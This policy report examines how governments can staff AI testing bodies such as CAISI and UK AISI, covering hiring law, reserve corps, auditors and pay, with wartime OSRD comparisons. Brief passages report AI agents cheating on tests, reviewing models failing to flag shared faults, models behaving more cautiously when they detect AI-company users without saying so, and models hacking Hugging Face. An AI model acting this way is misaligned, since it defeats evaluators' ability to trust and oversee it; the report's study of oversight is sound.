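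OSRD looked for the institution with the best people and facilities for each problem. In frontier AI, that institution is often the company whose model needs checking. A contract for OpenAI to study the dangers of its own model, by whatever method it liked, would give the government little more than OpenAI's opinion. This is the main reason to employ testers directly, as UK AISI does. Its staff can also run the same test on models from rival companies over several years.

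Building a test is easier to contract out than running one, and CAISSI has used a partner to build one. The partner, Scale AI, which builds AI tests for governments and businesses, released a chemistry benchmark (a standardised test for AI models) called DualChem on 28 October 2026. It has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a substance. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), experts selected the questions, evaluators with doctorate-level knowledge reviewed them, and Scale then tested about 30 frontier models on them.

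The models typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67 per cent. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use for a question, it usually answered. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

The division of labour resembles OSRD's. Scale asked which national security problem to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. That requires chemists and AI testers on the government's side. A model that answers an ambiguous question may be helping a student or a poisoner, and an official cannot tell from a score of 67 per cent how much the model would help a poisoner.

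The partnership between Scale and CAISI has been slow by wartime standards. They announced it in February 2025, and the first benchmark took 20 months, longer than the NDRC existed as an independent committee. Scale would not give details of its other work with CAISI, so the partnership may have produced more than this benchmark.

A government that pays for a secret test should own it, as OSRD owned the inventions from the laboratories it paid for. Fenkell argues that governments need their own tests because models learn widely distributed ones, which makes the scores meaningless. A firm that builds tests for both governments and companies has an obvious reason to reuse its work. Under a contract like OSRD's long form, the firm would own the test and could spoil it by selling it.

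### American routes for borrowing people

American law gives agencies several ways to bring in outsiders without the usual competitive hiring process, though most still take months unless the agency prepares in advance. One is secondment, in which a person works for the government temporarily while still employed elsewhere.

| Route | Use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignment | Universities, non-profit organisations and federally funded research centres lend staff for up to two years, with one extension of up to two more | Closed to for-profit companies and independent researchers |
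| Expert or consultant appointment | An agency appoints people from any employer and calls on them when needed | They may not do regular staff's work or cover staff shortages |
| Schedule A appointment | An agency fills certain kinds of post directly, such as urgent vacancies or scientific posts for university teachers | Urgent appointments last 30 days, with one 30-day extension; the agency pays the full salary |
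| Special government employee | A status for short-term officials, who can keep an outside salary and face lighter conflict-of-interest rules | The agency must expect no more than 130 days of work in a year |
| Contractor | A company's staff work for the agency without becoming officials | They may not make decisions that belong to the government |

Assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act can cost the government nothing, because the lending institution may agree to keep paying the salary. Borrowed staff can lead projects, although they can't supervise federal employees. The route suits university researchers and non-profit evaluators. But it excludes companies, including public benefit corporations such as Anthropic, and so misses most people with recent experience building frontier models. The lender can also end the assignment at any time, and may well want its AI experts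 back during the emergency for which the government borrowed them.

Consultants can come from AI companies and can keep their company salary if they waive their government pay. But they are barred from doing regular staff work, so as CAISI hires more testers of its own, it becomes harder to justify using consultants for testing.

Schedule A, a set of exceptions to normal hiring rules, has no such ban, and the Office of Personnel Management can add new exceptions without asking Congress. An engineer from an AI company who was hired this way and also had special government employee status could join CAISI's testers and keep a company salary, but only for about 130 days a year and not on matters that would affect the engineer's own shares. That is long enough to help with one model or one incident, but too short to build a cyber range, maintain it through several generations of models and learn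 how each one cheats on tests.

Contracts avoid most of these time limits. An agency can skip open competition in an urgent case, but it is better to sign standing contracts beforehand and place orders under them in an emergency. The Federal Emergency Management Agency already does this for disasters. A new standing contract usually takes several months or more to arrange, while an order under an existing one takes weeks.

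Agencies sometimes turn to the more flexible "other transaction agreement", which they used to fund much of the American research on Covid-19 vaccines and treatments. It is meant for research and prototypes, so an agency could hardly use it just to obtain staff. As of late 2025, the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, was not authorised to use it.

### The proposed reserve corps

All of these routes work better if the government chooses its people before it needs them. This is the idea behind surge capacity, in which the government arranges in advance for outside experts to join it briefly in an emergency. The most ambitious American proposal is a national AI reserve corps.

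An office inside a federal agency would recruit experts from companies, universities and non-profit groups, and arrange their security clearances before any emergency. These reservists would then go back to their normal jobs. Perhaps twice a year they would train with the agencies they might have to help, possibly alongside the big AI conferences that many of them attend. In a crisis the office would call up those with the right skills for days or weeks as special government employees. They would have job protection like that of military reservists, and their employers could top up their government pay.

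Every part of government that could host the corps has a drawback. The White House has prestige, but its programmes are vulnerable to a change of president. The Department of Energy has scientists and laboratories but does not specialise in emergencies. The Department of Homeland Security specialises in emergencies, but several researchers at frontier AI companies have said they would be less willing to work for it. NIST, CAISI's parent, knows the subject best but has the least capacity to run such a scheme.

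A bigger difficulty is that an AI emergency would probably involve a model from one of the companies that employ the reservists. That company would need its experts at the same time as the government, and the government might not want them investigating their own employer. The corps would therefore need enough people from each company to manage without the reservists from any one company, plus a good number from universities and non-profit groups.

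### A permanent core or a reserve?

Advocates of surge capacity argue that the government can't afford to keep hundreds of specialists at salaries that compete with private employers, and that its pay ceilings probably rule this out anyway. They also argue that the people who know most about the newest models are those who work on them every day, so an expert who leaves a frontier company for a government career slowly loses that advantage. A reserve also lets the government choose experts with different skills for a cyberattack than for a biological threat. These advocates think that crises need a separate arrangement, but they don't oppose permanent staff.

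Defenders of a permanent core reply that a state without its own experts cannot choose, direct or check outsiders. Federal hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to tell a strong AI researcher from a weak one, especially since some of the best have no advanced degree. For the same reason, contract rules require an agency that uses contractors for important work to have enough expertise of its own to evaluate what they produce and develop alternatives. Without that expertise, its officials would approve whatever the contractor recommended.

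Cost is a weaker argument against employing experts than it looks. UK AISI's whole budget and the Institute for Progress's estimate for a full-sized American centre are both below $90 million, a small sum for a national government. Governments would find it hard to justify hundreds of extra specialists waiting for a crisis, but they could justify a core of about a hundred who test models all year.

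The argument about stale knowledge is partly right. Testers who examine each major model before its release stay up to date on what models can do, and may know more about this than an engineer who sees only one company's products. But they fall behind on training methods, which the companies don't share with UK AISI. Experts borrowed from the companies could fill that gap, as far as their confidentiality duties allow.

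The events of spring 2026 favour building the core first. A reserve corps would have sent Washington good people when Mythos appeared, but unlike UK AISI's staff, they would have had no cyber ranges and nobody to explain earlier models' results. Reservists would have been more useful in the weeks that followed, for example by helping banks and hospitals find weaknesses that such a model could exploit.

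### Private auditors

A government could also leave much of the checking to auditors. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The companies later agreed that each would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). No date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

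This arrangement costs the taxpayer little and puts the burden on the companies, but the auditor's client then has an interest in the result. Financial auditors have the same problem, but they work to established standards and legal rules on independence. Krywko explains in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier model. Desai (2026) also asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the auditors, although she has a commercial interest in the answer because she runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments.

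Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a closer form of auditing in September 2026. Outside evaluators would work inside the company, with access similar to its own risk teams' and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to staff more than to documents. But he fears that auditors who have a desk at the company and are invited to Friday drinks would find it hard to criticise people they had befriended. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." A government's own testers face a milder version of this risk, because they have a different employer and office but still depend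 on good relations with the companies' engineers.

Amodei compared his evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison supports using government staff more than private auditors, because a bank supervisor works for a public authority with legal powers and the bank can't remove them. SE Gyges (2026) similarly argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR, the non-profit evaluator Amodei named as an example, has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it grants METR.

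There is some evidence that private auditors come from the same small circle as the people they audit. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. One of the lead outside investigators of the hack of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety official who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended and that METR takes no money from frontier companies.

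These are individual cases, and nobody has published a count of where auditors come from. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small, and that people from frontier companies are well placed to judge what models can do. Both points are fair, but they mean that auditors and AI company staff come from the same small group of experts. Private auditing therefore does little to solve the shortage, and if six companies hire auditors at the same time, they may make it worse by drawing people away from CAISSI.

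Larger firms could widen the pool of contractors. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for its clients, and its head of AI told Curi that many existing evaluations measure performance and neglect security flaws. Such firms have more staff and fewer personal ties to the AI companies, but it is less clear whether they have enough people who understand frontier models. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert in every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role it does not understand.

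Audits could still relieve a government of some routine work, such as checking that a company has the controls it promised. The government's permanent core of staff must then read the audits, compare them and notice what the auditor failed to ask.

### AI agents as staff

AI agents could reduce the number of people a government needs. Two OpenAI models solved UK AISI's newest cyber range, which is some of the best 2026 evidence that agents can do security research. Finding a way in took skilled, open-ended investigation, the kind governments pay experienced hackers to do. Such agents should also be able to help staff build new ranges and check them for mistakes.

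Software is also well suited to reading transcripts, and UK AISI relied on automated scans for the first pass after its July incident. A small body that left most of the first reading to software could test more models with the same staff, which would help CAISSI most.

The saving is real, but depending on the models under examination is risky. UK AISI has often seen agents cheat in tests, and an agent that does so may also cheat when it writes or marks one. A reviewing model from the same company as the tested model may share a fault with it and therefore fail to report it. UK AISI has also found that agents inside a testing laboratory are a security problem.

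Models also behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied the user's apparent identity. Krywko reports that the effect was small on average, but that models answered more cautiously and reasoned longer and more critically when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones do not. Transluce did not test government evaluators, but a reviewing model might well behave differently for them too, and its written reasoning might not show it.

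A government could use one company's model to review another's, because the two models are less likely to share faults. But it would then have to send transcripts of an unreleased model through a competitor's servers, and few companies would accept that. A model that the government can download and run on its own machines avoids this problem and stays available if a company withdraws its cooperation. Whichever model it chooses, the testing body should have staff read a random sample of the transcripts that the model passed as harmless, and it should keep enough staff to do this well.

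## How can a government find and appoint experts in weeks?

A government has to identify outside experts, persuade them to come and appoint them lawfully before they can start work. Speeding up only one of these steps gains little. The US Tech Force, a hiring programme launched in December 2025, had lists of tested candidates within about three months, but after eleven months only half the people it wanted were at work.

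### Finding the experts

In July 1940, the eight members of the NDRC, the American research committee, began recruiting other leading scientists, mostly people they already knew. That same summer, the committee surveyed universities about their laboratories, research staff and work under way. Staff came to call the resulting list "the Bible", according to Gross and Sampat, and used it throughout the war. OSRD's business office added new laboratories as it heard of them. A similar survey of industry followed after Pearl Harbor, mainly to find firms that could take a device from laboratory trials towards mass production.

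Recruiting through personal networks is fast because it combines finding candidates with judging their ability. A physicist who has worked with someone for years already knows how good they are. OSRD's medical committee also relied on its members' knowledge of their field. When nobody had submitted a proposal on an urgent problem, the members approached the researchers they thought most suitable.

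The drawback was that ten states received about 90 per cent of OSRD's research money, and the NDRC's leaders expected criticism for favouring so few institutions. It is hard to tell how much of this came from personal ties, because the NDRC also preferred contractors that already had the people and equipment. The survey at least gave the committee a way to find laboratories its members did not know.

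Recruiting through narrow networks is a bigger risk in AI oversight because the people who know the best model testers are often their current or former colleagues at AI companies. A body that recruits only through personal contacts could end up with a dozen people from one laboratory and nobody who understands pathogens. A list based on published papers misses people whose employers keep their work private.

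The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, has done some of the groundwork for a modern version of "the Bible". It sorts AI security experts into eight groups, including model evaluators, people who defend models against attack and hardware specialists. It recommends that every federal agency record which of these experts it already employs, what clearances they hold and whether they also know cybersecurity or biology.

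Some of these experts are much easier to find than others. The frontier companies employ hundreds of safety and security researchers. Academics are scattered across many departments, but they gather at big conferences such as NeurIPS. Independent researchers are easy to miss, since some have only a bachelor's degree and divide their time among several institutions.

A new testing body can copy the NDRC by recruiting its first handful of people through personal contacts and starting a wider survey of experts in the same week. The first recruits should come from different fields and employers so that they know different people. Somebody also has to keep the list of experts up to date, because AI researchers change jobs often.

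### Persuading them

Bletchley Park saved time by making its arrangements with academics before the war. A government that first contacts AI experts during an emergency will be asking them to leave their employers when there is little time to arrange it.

OSRD had to do much of its persuading after it started work. The war supplied most of the motivation, but some scientists and universities were wary of bureaucratic control, and OSRD's loose contracts helped reassure them. The agency also set up a personnel office that spent much of its time on draft deferments, to keep the Army from conscripting scientists already working on weapons.

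UK AISI cannot appeal to a war effort, and well-known researchers have done some of its recruiting. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to become the institute's research director and later its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, written in 2026, he recalls thinking that he was setting aside technical safety research. He believed most of that research belonged inside the companies, where researchers have fuller access to the newest models. He now calls this view "a bad take" and argues that company safety teams work within a fairly narrow range of strategies. Many company researchers probably share his earlier view, and he can respond to them from experience that a recruitment officer lacks.

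Irving was about to leave the institute for family reasons and used the essay to invite experienced researchers to apply for his job. He tells them that the institute's research turns into policy unusually directly and that they will have access to very senior decision-makers. He offers good mentors to people earlier in their careers. He also says the institute earned more freedom from the rest of government as it produced results. That freedom should appeal to scientists who worry about bureaucracy, as some did in 1940.

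This is one man's account of a place he loves, and we can't tell from it how many people joined because of him. Even a willing recruit may take months to arrive. Irving joined in December 2023 but officially started in April 2024, after some months of family travel and mathematics.

On 19 December 2025 the American centre put out an open call, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, which invited software engineers, AI researchers, biologists, and experts in cybersecurity and measurement to fill in a short form. Applicants could become federal employees or guest researchers, or work with the centre through a non-profit organisation. A public form can reach people whom nobody at the centre knows, but it does little to persuade someone who is happy at an AI company to leave. That takes a personal approach from somebody the candidate respects, and the centre has had no permanent director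 for much of 2026.

By 30 September 2026 none of the centre's six technical and partnership teams was hiring, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. NIST gives no reason, though the centre's small budget is a likely one. An expert who answered the call in December and became available in the autumn would have found no vacancy on these teams.

### Britain's way round open competition

British law requires departments to choose civil servants on merit through fair and open competition. In 2024 UK AISI told the Civil Service Commission, the independent regulator of this hiring, that the people AISI wanted were used to a much faster process. Their industry normally takes one week from application to onboarding, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The two bodies then worked out a new procedure.

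Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 allows the Civil Service Commission to exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. The Commission recognises ten kinds of exception, and UK AISI has used the one for temporary appointments.

The institute's ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), had to make a business case. It argued that the institute had to be set up quickly to meet an urgent goal, and that the rest of government lacked the specialised AI skills needed.

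The Commission must approve every exception for a post at director level or for a lower post that pays as much. Many of the institute's engineers earn that much, so DSIT would normally also have had to submit a separate case for each of them.

The Commission instead piloted a "class approval", which lets a department make a certain number of appointments before anyone knows who will fill them. The conditions for UK AISI covered the type of role and how the institute recruited, and candidates had to pass technical and behavioural interviews. The first allowance was small. The institute reported regularly on its use of the approvals, and the Commission checked that it met the conditions. Once satisfied, the Commission expanded the pilot and raised DSIT's allowance. It has since offered the same approach to other public bodies.

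Under a class approval, the regulator examines the hiring process once rather than examining each candidate. The institute can make an offer soon after the last interview if it has places left in its allowance, although the recruit may still have to wait for vetting.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people at the institute for April to September 2025, all on 24-month temporary appointments. They include the heads of testing and alignment, the chief information security officer, and several research and software engineers. That is a lot of senior or highly paid recruits in six months for a body with a little over 100 technical staff.

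The procedure's speed is less clear. The Commission gives one week as the standard candidates expect, but no figure for the institute's own hiring, and both bodies have an interest in presenting the pilot as a success. The arrangement also took time to build because the Commission extended its trust in stages. A government that wants to appoint people within weeks should therefore negotiate its first allowance before an emergency.

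### Why American hiring takes months

American agencies can also skip open competition by using the hiring routes described in the previous section. These routes still take three to six months on average, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

| Process | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI industry | About 1 week | Application to onboarding |
| One CAISI vacancy, December 2025 | 25 days | The period for applying |
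| Ordinary federal hiring | About 100 days | The standard competitive process |
| Expedited federal hiring | 3 to 6 months | Finding or hearing from a candidate to making an offer |
| US Tech Force | 11 months | Launch to about 500 of 1,000 recruits at work |

*US Tech Force*, from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the figure of 100 days for ordinary hiring, which makes the expedited routes look no faster. The two estimates may not measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that ranking applicants, the step that expedited hiring skips, does not take most of the time. An agency's lawyers must agree terms with a university's lawyers before the agency can borrow a researcher, and the agency must check that a consultant's job stays within the legal limits before appointing one. A security clearance can add months more.

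Ordinary procedure causes some of the delay. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* lists an application period of 4 to 29 December 2025 for an AI research scientist post at CAISI. That period alone was more than three times as long as the AI industry's whole hiring process. Candidates also had to apply through the federal jobs website, even if they had already submitted CAISI's expression-of-interest form.

The US Tech Force is the largest recent test of whether the federal government can do better. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, announced it on 15 December 2025, aiming to recruit 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for terms of up to two years. OPM advertises the posts and tests applicants, then individual agencies choose, hire and pay them.

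OPM found candidates quickly. Applications closed on 2 February, and agencies received the first lists of eligible software and data engineers in March, according to Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates* (2026). Getting them into their jobs was much slower. Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) reports that by May the programme had hired between 180 and 200 people, but only 10 had started work. About 60 had started by June. On 17 November OPM's director, Scott Kupor, put the number at just about 500, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

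Kupor says the programme is going really well, and OPM still expects to reach its goal. The programme has hired about twice as many people as the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge, which hired around 250 in a year. But the government pushed out almost 20,000 technology workers in 2025, so even the full 1,000 hires would replace only a small share of them.

The delay has mostly mundane causes. Kupor told Nextgov/FCW that personnel officials were confused about which rules applied. Agencies usually have to give priority to qualified federal employees who have been laid off, but this rule does not cover Tech Force jobs. Agencies were also not used to hiring from a central list. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said that onboarding took a long time even when Tech Force supplied the candidates. Pete Waterman, who directs a federal programme for approving cloud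 services, wrote in a post that the preference given to military veterans had made hiring difficult. His agency temporarily put him on leave because of the post.

An exemption from a rule saves no time if the personnel office doesn't know about it. OPM has responded by trying to get agencies' personnel chiefs and senior political officials to work more closely together, so that they can settle such questions faster. The Institute for Law & AI had suggested that each agency appoint a high-ranking Tech Force director. It pointed to the Presidential Management Fellows, an older programme in which OPM also chose the finalists and left the hiring to agencies. In the ten years before the programme ended in 2025, half the finalists, on average, never got a federal job.

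Tech Force is better evidence about how to appoint engineers than about how to staff AI oversight. Most of its projects modernise government computer systems or help agencies use AI, and its list of typical work does not include testing frontier models. Five hundred new engineers may therefore include very few who could help CAISI.

### Who can judge the candidates?

Fast hiring is useful only if the government picks the right people, and personnel officers have little evidence they can use to judge an AI researcher. The field is young, and job titles vary between companies. The best evidence of ability is often code or an experiment, which only another specialist can assess.

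Under a NIST notice for a technical post on CAISI's Frontier Assessment team, NIST's personnel office decides who is eligible and reads only the first two pages of a résumé. Applicants must meet the general federal requirements for information technology jobs, which call for experience that demonstrates attention to detail, customer service, oral communication and problem solving. They also need a year of specialised work in machine learning or software equivalent to a particular federal grade. Someone who has spent three years at a start-up testing chatbots by attacking them has never had a federal grade, so a personnel officer has to guess which grade that work matches.

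The notice has some strengths. It doesn't count education towards the requirements, so a researcher without a degree can qualify. NIST issued it under direct-hire authority, a power to fill shortage occupations quickly. Under this authority, nobody ranks the applicants and veterans' preference does not apply. Everyone who meets the minimum requirements goes forward to the hiring official, who can apply technical judgement. But that official never sees applicants whom the personnel office has wrongly rejected.

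UK AISI's technical interviews test candidates' expertise directly, but they only work if the interviewers are experts themselves. A new body has no experts yet, so it can find its first few people through personal contacts or borrow university researchers to interview candidates. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that agencies hire recruiters who know the AI field and train their existing ones. A bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in December 2025 would strengthen federal hiring teams' ability to assess AI candidates.

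### Does skipping competition invite favouritism?

Open competition makes it harder for ministers and officials to give jobs to their friends. Favouritism is a serious danger for a testing body, because staff who owe their posts to a minister may hesitate to give that minister bad news. Hiring through personal networks increases the risk, since researchers can favour their former colleagues too.

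In 2024 Britain had a row about favouritism in government appointments, and it reached DSIT, the ministry that houses UK AISI. DSIT had appointed as a director general a former partner at a consultancy. The consultancy had paid for her to work in the office of Peter Kyle, later the science secretary, while his party was in opposition, a donation in kind worth more than £65,000, according to the BBC's *Watchdog 'largely satisfied' after cronyism row review*. Documents that DSIT listed in response to a freedom of information request show that it used the exception for temporary appointments, which UK AISI also uses. None of this shows that she was unsuited to the job. But the exception requires only an urgent or short-term need, not rare skills, so by itself it gives little protection against favouritism.

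The row led to the Civil Service Commission's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024), which examined 550 appointments made in July and August 2024. The Commission was largely satisfied and found two minor breaches, both in record-keeping. But in some cases departments had not properly explained why they chose a particular person or why they could not hold a competition. Some had asked for the maximum of two years without saying why.

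The review is only partly reassuring about AI experts because it left out the most senior and highly paid appointments, which the Civil Service Commission approves itself. In 2024–25 the Commission considered 461 requests of various kinds, refused 8 and granted 32 only in part. The small number of refusals could mean that departments send in few weak cases because they discuss them with the Commission beforehand, or that the Commission is too willing to agree.

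UK AISI's class approvals have stronger safeguards than the exception that allows them. The Commission sets the conditions before the institute has named anyone, which makes it harder to design a post around a friend. Candidates would also find it difficult to pass a technical interview through connections alone. The appointments are temporary, and a recruit who wants to become permanent by the usual route must go through a merit-based assessment that the Commission has approved.

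The Commission also publishes the names and job titles of recruits at the higher pay level, but only every six months and without saying how the institute found them or whom else it considered. After the row, Thomas (2024) argued in *More transparency is needed to support impartial civil service appointments* that a simple change to improve transparency would help. The Commission already tells departments to record how they identified each person they appoint without a competition. If it published a short version of that record beside each name, outsiders could see how many of the institute's recruits came through its staff's contacts, and hiring would take no longer.

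## What must a government pay its experts?

UK AISI pays its technical staff at most £145,000 a year, and the American centre's highest advertised salary is worth about the same. AI companies pay much more. Recruiting was easier for the American government in the Second World War, when it could usually get scientists by matching their existing salaries.

### Wartime pay

Most scientists working under OSRD's contracts stayed on their employers' payrolls, so they kept their existing salaries. The principle behind the contracts was "no loss, no gain", according to Roger Geiger, a historian of American universities.

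Bush and the other scientists on the NDRC served without pay and kept their posts at their home institutions, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information. The term "dollar-a-year men" properly refers to business executives, though people sometimes use it for volunteers like these. The encyclopedia entry *Dollar-a-Year Man* dates the practice to 1917, when merchants, manufacturers and bankers joined the government for a token dollar plus expenses. In the Second World War, Roosevelt recruited business leaders on the same terms to head agencies such as the War Production Board, according to a history textbook from Macmillan. Many still drew large salaries from their companies, and Time reported that Donald Nelson, the new head of war production, had to defend them in public.

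Matching existing pay worked for OSRD because most of the scientists it wanted were academics, whose modest salaries the government could afford to match. This avoided haggling, and a professor could return to the same job after the war.

The principle caused more trouble at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, because its staff came from jobs with very different pay. The laboratory paid some scientists their previous salary, and gave professors on ten-month contracts a fifth more to cover the whole year. It paid others on an OSRD scale based on their degrees and how long they had held them. Scientists from industry therefore earned more than those from universities. Technicians, whom the laboratory had to hire at market rates, often earned more than the young scientists who ranked above them.

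In June 1943 the new personnel director at Los Alamos proposed a policy to address the pay gaps. He waited until February 1944 for approval, and until then the laboratory had no system for promotions. It kept growing despite these grievances, but the war gave its staff a reason to stay. A peacetime testing body with the same pay gaps might lose people.

A modern version of "no loss, no gain" would also cost far more. According to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, the median software engineer in the AI industry earns over $500,000 a year. The figure is approximate because it comes from Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their own pay, usually including shares. If the government borrowed such an engineer on the terms OSRD gave companies, which added 100 per cent for overheads, it would pay about $1 million a year.

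The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, also cites a reported offer from Meta of up to $1.5 billion. Very few people receive offers near that size, so a government planning a team of a hundred can ignore them. The median is the more useful comparison, and it is still about two and a half times the highest ordinary federal salary.

### What governments pay now

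The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gets closer to market pay by adding a technical allowance to a base salary. Its job advert *Misuse Red Team*, which closed on 30 September 2026, lists five levels.

| Level | Total salary | Base | Technical allowance | Allowance as a share of base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | 63–88% |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | 79–101% |
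| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | 70–87% |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | 68–81% |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | 94% |

At the top level, the allowance is nearly as large as the base salary. The institute sets these salaries outside the pay framework for the government's other digital specialists, arguing that the work requires deep expertise in frontier AI. Splitting the salary also saves money, because the institute pays its 28.97 per cent pension contribution on the base alone. At the top level, that comes to about £21,600, compared with about £42,000 if it were paid on the whole salary.

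The total pay advertised by the AI Security Institute did not change at any level between 2025 and 2026. In 2025 the top salary was made up of £68,770 in base pay and £76,230 in allowance. By 2026 the base had gone up by £5,835 and the allowance had gone down by the same amount, so a researcher at the top level now builds up pension on a larger base but gets the same total salary.

Most federal office staff in the United States are paid on a scale called the General Schedule. Its ceiling rose by 1 per cent, from $195,200 in 2025 to $197,200 in January 2026 (Kupor, *January 2026 Pay Adjustments*, 2025). In February, CAISI advertised a post paying $121,785 to $197,200 (NIST, *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems*, 2026).

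The government can pay some people more than this. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* gives a range of $151,661 to $228,000 for senior specialists and scientists, but the maximum is $209,600 at an agency without a certified appraisal system for them. Agencies can also pay annual bonuses of up to 25 per cent of salary, or 50 per cent with OPM's approval, according to the America First Policy Institute. A separate cap limits salary plus bonuses to $253,100 for most staff and $292,300 for senior scientists under a certified system.

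A researcher at the General Schedule ceiling who received a 25 per cent bonus would therefore earn $246,500. A senior scientist on $228,000 with the same bonus would earn $285,000, which is 45 per cent more than the top salary in CAISI's advert. In principle, the centre could offer this without a new law. OPM could go further by granting "critical position pay", which lets certain posts exceed the usual maximum.

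Outside consultants are paid worse. NIST's *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages* lists rates of $484 to $630 a day at the highest grade and suggests that managers start at the bottom of the range. Managers need supporting documents to justify a higher rate based on the person's private earnings. An engineer on $500,000 a year earns about $1,900 per working day. The low rates matter most to independent researchers, who may have no other income while they work for the government.

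UK AISI's top salary, converted at the exchange rate used earlier for its budget, is about $193,000, slightly less than the General Schedule ceiling. The pay ceiling therefore can't be the main reason CAISI has so many fewer staff. It may still hurt CAISI more, because its recruits have better-paid alternatives nearby. NIST (2025) advertised a CAISI post with two possible locations, one of which was San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

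### How many people a budget buys

Salary is only part of what an expert costs. The Institute for Progress published a cost model for the American centre that can be used to estimate how many people a given budget would support. It uses a salary of $195,200 for everyone and multiplies this by 1.8 to cover benefits, buildings and administration. The multiplier comes from NIST's accounts, in which internal operations cost 1.78 times as much as salaries.

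The calculation for one person runs as follows:

- $195,200 × 1.8 = $351,360 for salary and associated costs
- $351,360 × 1.10 = $386,496 after adding 10 per cent for other overheads
- $386,496 × 1.18 = about $456,000 after adding 10 per cent for contracts and grants and 8 per cent for computing power

At that rate, the centre's regular appropriation of $10 million pays for about 22 people. The think tank's minimal version, at $26 million, would have about 57, and its full version, at $84 million, about 184. These headcounts are estimates based on the model's stated assumptions.

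The model's other figures allow a rough check of the 184 estimate. The Institute for Progress divides the full centre's work into four areas costing $3.5 million, $24.6 million, $13.7 million and $10.2 million. Dividing each by $351,360 gives almost exactly 10, 70, 39 and 29 people, or 148 in total, so these sums appear to cover staff alone. The think tank also assumes one leader or support employee for every six to ten technical staff, which would bring the total to 163 to 173 people and the cost to $74 million to $79 million. Its headline figure is "up to" $84 million, so 184 is best read as an upper estimate.

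The flat salary is the model's weakest assumption. As the think tank acknowledges, it is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers, who would need more than the General Schedule allows. Suppose that a fifth of the staff are senior and that their pay doubles to $390,400. The average cost per person rises to about $495,000 if only salaries increase, or by 20 per cent to about $547,000 if all other costs rise in proportion. The true figure lies between the two, because pension contributions grow with pay but spending on offices and computing power does not.

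| Annual budget | Everyone on $195,200 | A fifth of staff on double pay | Everyone on $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 22 people | 18–20 | 9–13 |
| $26 million | 57 people | 48–53 | 22–34 |
| $84 million | 184 people | 153–170 | 72–110 |

A centre that kept all 184 people and doubled the pay of the most senior 37 would need between $7 million and $17 million more a year. That is a lot for a body with a budget of $10 million, but little for a national government. Even if it paid everyone the industry median, the full centre could still employ a staff of useful size. The law limits pay more than cost does, because a salary of $390,400 is far above every ordinary federal cap.

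### Why people accept less

Many of UK AISI's staff turned down far higher pay than any of these scales offer. Geoffrey Irving's *Reflections on AISI* is the most detailed account of why a senior researcher might accept less. Irving calls the institute his favourite job so far and the first organisation he has worked in where everyone takes AI seriously and wants to improve the world.

Access to decisions mattered to him as well. In his first few days, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the safety commitments that AI companies were about to make at a summit in Seoul. An engineer who joins an AI company is unlikely to advise a government so soon. He also particularly enjoyed meetings where machine-learning researchers, civil servants and lawyers worked out together how the government should deal with AI.

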